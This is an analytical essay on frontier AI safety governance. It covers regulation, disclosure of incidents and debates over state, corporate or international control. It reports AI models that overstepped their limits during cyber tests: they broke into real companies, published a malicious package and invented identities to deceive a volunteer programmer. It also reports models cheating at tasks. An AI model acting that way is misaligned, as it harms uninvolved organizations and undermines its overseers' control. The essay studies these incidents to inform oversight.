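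Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the French company Mistral came last. No company got more than a C- for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from highly advanced AI. The changes at the top are too small to be meaningful. Anthropic and xAI scored far apart, though both are American firms under the same federal law, which supports the prediction that organizations of the same type differ widely. The scores can't show whether types differ from each other, because the experts graded only companies.

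The grades mostly reflect what companies have written down, a weakness they share with the inspections at Dugway. A company that publishes a detailed framework can earn a higher grade whether or not its engineers follow it. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. It also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, seven weeks before the two highest-ranked companies began to disclose that their models had attacked real organizations.

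### What the law now requires

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to comply with it, according to METR. Each company can still choose its own thresholds. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for these firms, since a developer counts as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year.

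The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A model that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone may not qualify. A laboratory that holds select agents, by contrast, must report a spill even if nobody falls ill.

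The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the law behind the code binds companies either way. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. This addresses one of the institute's complaints, that companies often describe their thresholds too vaguely to test. The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Regulators keep these reports confidential, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company met the deadline.

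### Tests that reached the real internet

Developers test how well a new model can hack before they release it. In a common exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers switch off many of the usual safeguards to see everything the model can do. This is safe only if the model can't reach any computers outside the test.

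On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges an early warning in late May, when one of the company's teams saw agents (models that work on their own over many steps) leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage on July 5 did not understand the significance of what the team had seen. They repaired the damaged system and resumed testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began within a week. Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

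The announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, starting on July 23. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and found three similar cases the next day. On July 27 it notified the two victims it could reach, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. It disclosed the cases publicly on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic's models, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to escape their test environment to reach the internet, because the test machines were already connected. An outside company called Irregular had built the tests, and the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic attributed the connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had noticed it, whereas the two organizations at Pirbright knew that their shared drain was broken. *Google is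 the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the AI developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords from it to get into the company's database. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real business with the same name as its fictional target. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

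Anthropic's search had missed a fourth case, from January. Staff found it in August while collecting files for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate. The company then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and found no others as serious.

The July post is unusual because it gives the total number of test runs. Six of 141,006 led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a civilian government body, says that agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. That rate is almost 2,000 times as high, but the difference is a poor measure of how careful each organization was. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, its count includes failed attempts, and mistakes in the instructions made the task look impossible in some runs.

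The British case shows that a government tester can make the same kind of error as a firm. In earlier years the institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admits that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. On July 28 its general security system, which was not designed to monitor the test, detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. By then, Mythos 5 had invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, and it had failed only because the volunteer was suspicious.

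### Who told the public

Irregular's faulty setup had also affected other customers. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports that Meta confirmed its case on August 5, after the news site The Information revealed it. Meta promised a full account once it had all the facts. On September 18, after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords.

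| Organization | Break-ins | When it found out | When the public found out | First public source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | July 20 | July 21 | The victim, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | September | Anthropic |
| AI Security Institute | July (attempts) | July 28 | August 4 | The institute |
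| Meta | Not public | Late July | August 5 | The press |
| Google | May | Late July | September 18 | The press |

Irregular says it notified all the affected developers in late July, which means Anthropic told the public within a week of discovering its first cases, while Google waited about seven weeks and spoke only when a newspaper had the story. Both had used the same contractor and had the same fault, so Google's delay must have come from choice or internal procedure. Google says it contacted the companies that Gemini had entered, which matters more to them than a press release, but other developers could have learned from an earlier announcement.

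Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, had no reason to keep quiet and had already made it public, so OpenAI had less choice about disclosing it than the dates suggest. Without Hugging Face's disclosure, Anthropic might not have looked for its own cases, and Irregular might not have found the others.

The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google are also closer to one accident at a shared supplier than to three independent accidents, so they are poor evidence about how often AI firms in general make such mistakes. The Office of Naval Reactors or INPO would have wanted every operator to learn of such a fault at once, but AI developers had no equivalent body to spread the warning.

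### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It said the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise, and it found it somewhat reassuring that its newest model had stopped by itself. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this, saying it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

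Anthropic tested its first explanation by rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents, with altered evidence. When it gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model continued the attack in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop looked partly like luck. The company concluded that its models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

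It then simulated the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A simulation may not predict how a model would behave on the real internet. Still, 30% is a high rate for a model the company sells.

This correction took about six weeks, whereas INSAG took six years to correct its report on Chernobyl. Anthropic had better access to the evidence than INSAG did, but it also had an interest in finding that the test was badly configured, because that is easier to fix than a flaw in the product. This makes the September assessment more credible than the July one. METR's investigation should provide a better check, because Anthropic agreed to let METR see the records and question employees.

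### Repairs and outside pressure

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused hacking tests of unreleased models and some of its training. It resumed the tests with software that blocks attempts to leave the test environment and alerts a person. Outside testers must now cut off the internet by default, verify this before each test and confirm that the task has a solution. They must also phrase limits as orders such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left a connection open and the claim "You do not have internet access" turns out to be false.

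Cutting the connection, like using remote control at Los Alamos, doesn't depend on anyone being careful, whereas a written instruction works only if the model follows it.

Anthropic had also accepted some expensive delays before the incidents. In April 2026, it stopped changing its training environments (the simulated tasks from which a model learns) for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Managers chose to slow down without a regulator's order, which counts against the prediction that firms always put speed first. But this evidence comes from Anthropic's own account, where the company also admits that staff had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. In its April security work, Anthropic had also overlooked tests by outside companies.

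OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, delayed some training and tightened its controls on internet access. It also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate and publish their own report.

Politicians were less satisfied, and a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards for testing and containment and a duty to disclose incidents. In October, a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, assigned Emil Michael to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The Force later gave developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. None was law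 in early December.

The US government has already intervened in model releases. It asked OpenAI to limit a new model to trusted partners at first and told Anthropic to restrict two of its models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). However, the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so outsiders can't read and criticize the government's thresholds as they can a company's.

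### What employees say

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

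OpenAI and Anthropic both replied without contradicting the employees. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back.

"Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. A questionnaire like the one the Navy gives its aviators would be more informative, if people answered it more carefully. Still, these employees work with models that outsiders can't examine, and in July more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a letter asking for government help to slow automated AI development. Anthropic says some of its senior leaders signed.

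Meta employees raised concerns about Muse, a personal assistant already in public use. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) cites internal posts about Muse doing things nobody had asked it to do. Staff feared that it was mixing up different people's conversations and could expose private data.

These reports could reflect either a good or a bad safety culture. Staff who speak openly inside a company may be helping it catch problems, as sailors do on a carrier deck, while those who go to the press may have found that nobody inside was listening.

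### Cheating rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing results on how often AI agents cheat at tasks. It tested the agents in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

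The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Google's two models are nearly as far apart as the best and worst developers, though Google presumably did not have two such different safety cultures. The rates measure model behavior, which depends on a model's size, age and training as well as on how much its developer cares about safety, so they would be a poor way to rank organizations.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that models anyone can download did worst overall. Developers can't easily add safeguards to these models once people have copied them. The top result also deserves an independent check, because Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. This connection isn't evidence that the figures are wrong, and another tester could easily verify them.

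### Armed forces

The US Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," realistic testing and, for many systems, approval by senior officials before both development and use. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior officials' review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

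On paper, this is stricter than anything American law required of AI firms at the time, but the department has reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational tests of weapons, including those with AI, from 94 people to about 46. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the department told officials to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of public release, and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI.

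Military AI has no public equivalent of the firms' incident reports. GAO found in 2023 that the US Department of Defense had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, but that audit covered paperwork rather than accidents. The most relevant known accidents involve older automation. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American plane by mistake, killing three airmen. Investigators found that crews had relied too heavily on the system's automation. The armed forces may have had few accidents with frontier AI, or they may have classified the accidents that occurred.

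Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that adopting commercial AI lowers military standards. Engineers of safety-critical systems traditionally decide in advance how often a part may fail, then must show that it meets that limit. AI companies instead test for certain dangerous abilities and set their own thresholds. If the armed forces accept a model on those terms, they may use it for targeting or intelligence without the evidence they would require for an aircraft or a reactor. Khlaaf and West think that talk of an arms race makes this easier to justify.

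The argument is strongest for weapons and weakest for office work, where an unreliable model may do little harm. A defender of the department could reply that the directive still requires realistic tests of any autonomous weapon, whoever made the software, but that reply is less convincing because the testing office has lost staff.

AI suppliers have become more willing to do military work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned it but reversed course between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The sharpest dispute was over the remaining limits. In February 2026, the Defense Department insisted that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models, but the company refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose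 the armed forces to sabotage, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic.

A supplier may also be unable to find out how a customer used its system. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes a reported link between Anthropic's AI and an American strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Minab, Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a person made the final decision. Nobody has publicly established what part the AI played, if any. If it contributed to an error, the engineers who could correct it may never see the evidence.

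### Universities

Most universities cannot afford the computing power to train a frontier model, so they have no comparable record of accidents with one, but they do run experiments with other people's models. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum to test whether the comments could change people's minds. Some were written as if by a rape victim or a trauma counselor. An ethics committee had advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the researchers agreed not to publish the results.

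American ethics boards examine research on people, so a project that trains a model on existing text may never reach them. Under federal rules, the boards should also not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. A board could therefore object to a badly worded consent form in a study of AI and biology, but not to the danger that the finished model would help someone make a weapon. Stanford has tried to fill this gap by requiring applicants for some of its AI grants to explain, before they receive any money, the risks to society and how they would reduce them.

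Academics have contributed by finding flaws in companies' models. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, the same period Project Zero uses for software flaws. Six of the seven experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index also hold university posts.

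Professors mostly depend on the companies for access to models. Shayne Longpre and colleagues pointed out in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that independent researchers often lack both legal protection when they test commercial models and a clear way to report flaws that affect several developers at once. Professors can usually test only released models, and the models that worried employees in November had not yet been released.

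## Arguments over who should hold frontier AI

Companies were the first to build the most powerful AI because they could raise the money and hire the researchers, not because anyone decided they should. Some critics want to hand frontier AI to the state or an international laboratory, while others would leave it with the firms and change the rules they work under.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

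The Manhattan Project was the secret program, under Army command, that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Gibbons (2026) quotes this recommendation in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and thinks such nuclear comparisons are misleading policymakers.

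Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a detailed case for a single national project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a government project could protect its models from Chinese spies, which AI companies could not do. It would also stop American firms from racing one another. If the project got well ahead of China, it could use part of its lead for safety, and one chain of command could halt all the work.

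The Manhattan Project is weak evidence for some of these gains. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The government also did not use its power to stop the project when it became clear, by late 1944, that Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left on grounds of conscience. Officials who can halt a program are usually also under orders to make it succeed, as the Energy Department's officials were at Rocky Flats.

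Nationalizing American firms could also replace a race between companies with a race between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such a race would promote secrecy, take time and money away from safety research, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind would be worse.

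Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, tentatively concluded in 2024 that merging Western AI development into one project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Many Americans worry about the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Gibbons sees the same danger in the heads of AI firms, who decide more or less alone what to release. Her argument counts against any holder of frontier AI that lacks internal checks.

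Some people want public ownership for reasons unrelated to China. The journalist Spencer Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to take the AI companies from their owners without compensation. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) objects to a draft bill backed by Anthropic. As he describes it, regulators would block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. His objection is a little unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal, but it is reasonable to worry about a company helping to choose the threshold. His own proposal also has a weakness, because it would give the technology to the same security agencies whose closeness to the firms alarms him.

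In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues against any form of state ownership of AI companies. He is responding partly to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company, and partly to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares. Thierer worries mainly that officials would choose which firms and methods to support, and that innovation would suffer. People who want AI to slow down may not mind that. A stronger safety objection is that a government with shares in a company loses money when it orders that company to stop.

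### Firms under regulation

Firms already employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and they can fix problems quickly. For example, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began to look for break-ins. If a company holds the models, a regulator can also punish it without the government having to punish itself.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that careful firms can improve the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field. The retreat from pledges to pause suggests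 that the effect is weaker for expensive practices.

Pressure from investors can conflict with caution about safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not go public until it could make confident decisions about safety, though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

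Such valuations don't guarantee that a company could pay for the harm it causes, because its share price would probably collapse after a disaster, just when it needed the money.

Regulators of other dangerous industries often require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument, and the regulator treats the system as unsafe until convinced. Buhl, Sett and colleagues trace the method in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) to accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s, after which critics complained that design rules did not make companies examine the safety of a whole system.

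There is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and critics say they can create false confidence. The difficulty is greater for AI. Buhl and colleagues think a developer can argue today that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but that nobody yet knows how to make a reliable safety case for a much more dangerous one. A regulator that insisted on reliable safety cases might therefore have to refuse permission for the most powerful models, whoever built them.

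### A CERN for AI

CERN is a European physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an AI equivalent in 2017, and people have since used "CERN for AI" to mean very different things. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised something "akin to a CERN for AI", by which she meant large computing centers that European scientists and companies could share. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a closed international body that would be the only organization allowed to build the most advanced AI.

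A laboratory without shareholders would have no sales to protect, and outside scientists could check its work if it published as CERN does. CERN's founding convention bars military work and requires the organization to make its results generally available. Those rules suit particle physics because a collider, unlike an AI model, cannot be copied as a file. An AI laboratory that followed them would make its discoveries available to everyone, including people who would misuse them. Supporters therefore have to choose between CERN's openness and the secrecy needed to protect a dangerous model. The 2023 proposal calls for secrecy, which removes much of the appeal of a university-like laboratory.

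Most scientists who use CERN work for universities elsewhere, but they can't run an experiment without its accelerator. A similar AI laboratory that owned the computers could cut off a careless team, which UCLA's safety staff could not easily do to a professor with his own grant. Funding such a laboratory would be harder than controlling its investigators. OpenAI was seeking more than ten times CERN's annual spending in one funding round.

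An international laboratory would also end the race only if everyone else agreed to stop, which would require inspecting other countries' data centers. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that rivals have cooperated on safety before. They say the United States shared with the Soviet Union a technology that locks nuclear weapons with a code.

### Testing the analogies

Each proposal's appeal comes from an institution with a good record. The table compares frontier AI with three such institutions on five features that may explain their records.

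| Feature | Naval reactors | Nuclear power operators | Pathogen laboratories | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard understood in advance | Mostly | Mostly, though operators underestimated tsunamis and corrosion | Mostly for natural strains, less for altered ones | No |
| Physical containment | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a small leak can multiply | Partly: chips stay put, but models can spread |
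| Slow pace | Yes, crews run the same designs for years | Yes | Partly | No |
| Repeated trials to learn from | Yes | Yes | Partly, because reporting is poor | Partly: many tests, but each new model differs |
| Independent body able to stop work | Partly: independent of captains, but inside the government | Yes | Yes, for listed agents | Rarely |

AI is much less well understood than nuclear power. Wasil and colleagues note that designers of American reactors must show that serious damage to the core would happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can attempt that calculation because they know how pumps and pipes fail. Purely as an illustration, Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the chance of AI escaping human control, but no one has a comparable way to calculate whether a model meets it.

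AI is also harder to contain than nuclear technology. Governments can usually notice a shipment of reactors or centrifuges, and nuclear power stations do not need bomb-grade uranium. Klyman and Piliero find no similar way to separate peaceful from harmful AI, since a model that helps to design drugs might also help to design a nerve agent. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall it. Advanced chips are the main exception, because few countries can make them and training a frontier model takes many of them.

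The US government has pressed firms to restrict some models, and European law lets regulators order a model off the European market. Neither that pressure nor that law requires an American company to get a license before it trains a model and uses it internally.

The naval reactor program is therefore weak evidence for giving AI to the armed forces. Its strict training and independent engineers surely helped, but physicists understood the reactors, and the technology changed slowly. Pathogen laboratories, especially those that alter viruses, are a closer match to AI, and their record does not clearly favor any type of owner. A change of owner would also do little to create the conditions for safety that AI lacks. Laws could slow AI development and create a body with the power to stop work, whether or not the firms stayed private.

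### When racing matters more than the owner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of *n* teams competing to create the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

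A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same precautions, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to a rival, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

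*s* = µ/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. If µ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions.

The model leaves out who owns the teams. To include this, suppose any team's AI also has a chance *b* of causing a disaster through ordinary carelessness, whatever precautions the team chose. This shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so *s* stays the same and the total risk becomes 1 − (1 − *b*)*s*. The table uses invented numbers, with µ set at 1 and *b* at 5% for a careful type of institution and 15% for a careless one.

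| Race | Teams | Enmity | Precautions | Risk if careful | Risk if careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms | 5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 62% | 66% |
| Three firms | 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 37% | 43% |
| Two hostile states | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 53% | 58% |
| Two less hostile teams | 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 5% | 15% |

In the first three races, the careful type of institution lowers the risk by only four to seven percentage points. In the last race, nobody has a reason to cut precautions, so all of the risk comes from the type of institution. Competition therefore matters more than ownership when there are many teams, when they dislike one another, or when cutting corners gives a big advantage.

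The table also shows why nationalization could either raise or lower the risk. Replacing five firms with two hostile states lowers it from 62% to 53%, but replacing three firms with them raises it from 37% to 53%, because the extra hostility adds more risk than having one fewer racer removes.

A real race lasts for years, and the competitors can watch one another and negotiate. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model some of this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms advance while safety research catches up at a steady rate, and the leading firm can stop to wait for safety research or for its rival. When the danger is moderate, both endless racing and taking turns to wait are stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

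These models disagree about openness, so theory alone is a poor guide to whether a laboratory should be open or secret. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. With two hostile teams and µ at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because weak teams then take more risks. But Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reports that hidden capabilities make waiting harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In Gan's own model, firms that published every finding immediately would slow to the pace they would choose jointly, since none could get ahead.

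### Slowing firms down without replacing them

Several proposals from 2026 address the race to develop frontier AI rather than who owns it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind about slowing down after AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He still opposes stopping altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

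His September 2026 plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do with their supervisors. Democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on speed, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. If Fudenberg and Koh are right that expectations matter, the evaluators may be most useful for assuring each firm that its rivals are also waiting.

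That same month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and contains no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding." Amodei said it was only a start, while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

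In Gan's model, audits without a speed limit would leave most of the danger. Gan assumes that three racing firms would take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. Making every firm devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, would cut the risk only to 53.6%. The 75% figure comes from another group's worked example, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the percentages.

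In November, Amodei proposed a law under which a firm could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It had already delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The newspaper saw the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and the price had briefly fallen below the initial $83.

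Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that a 14-day delay for each of six more generations of models would total only 84 days. The same arithmetic gives 360 to 540 days for the delays that Amodei wants the law to impose, which is close to the low end of Amodei's target of one to two years. The true delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop even if its rivals do not.

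Gan's results partly support both men. When one firm slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less, so the firm's restraint helps much less than a common rule would. A common rule looks unlikely for now. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside his own company.

Any limit also needs someone to check it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of audit. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The audits would cover models that a company uses only internally, which product tests miss. Brundage and colleagues also want rules to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and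 an official body to audit the auditors. Several co-authors work for groups that test AI models and could gain from such a system, but Dugway and Davis-Besse show the need for independent checks.

### Which danger matters most

People who disagree about the right holder often fear different things.

If accidents are the main concern, the speed of development and outside scrutiny matter most. Private firms with a common limit on how fast they develop AI, and with outside evaluators working inside them, look safer than a secret national project racing China. An international laboratory could be safer still if it had no rivals, but it would add to the race if it became another competitor.

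The risk of theft is a reason for the state to hold frontier AI, because it can vet staff, guard buildings and prosecute spies. But state security has failed before. Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project, and an exploit was stolen from the NSA. A company can also adopt many of the same precautions, which further reduces the state's advantage. An open laboratory would be the worst choice for preventing theft.

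Outsiders can also misuse a model without stealing it, by buying access. A military program would have few customers, so this would be a small problem, but the public would lose most of the benefits. Firms can screen users and watch for suspicious requests, though they lose money when they turn customers away. Publishing a model for anyone to download is the riskiest option, because people can cheaply remove its safeguards.

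The risk that the holder will misuse the AI reverses much of this reasoning. A government that controlled the only frontier AI would also control the army and the police, and could classify the evidence of abuse. A single dominant company would be dangerous too, but courts and regulators could still act against it. Several competing firms are safer in this respect, since each limits what the others can do. But competition also makes accidents more likely. A shared limit on the pace of development therefore has an advantage over a merger, because it slows the race while leaving more than one organization in it.
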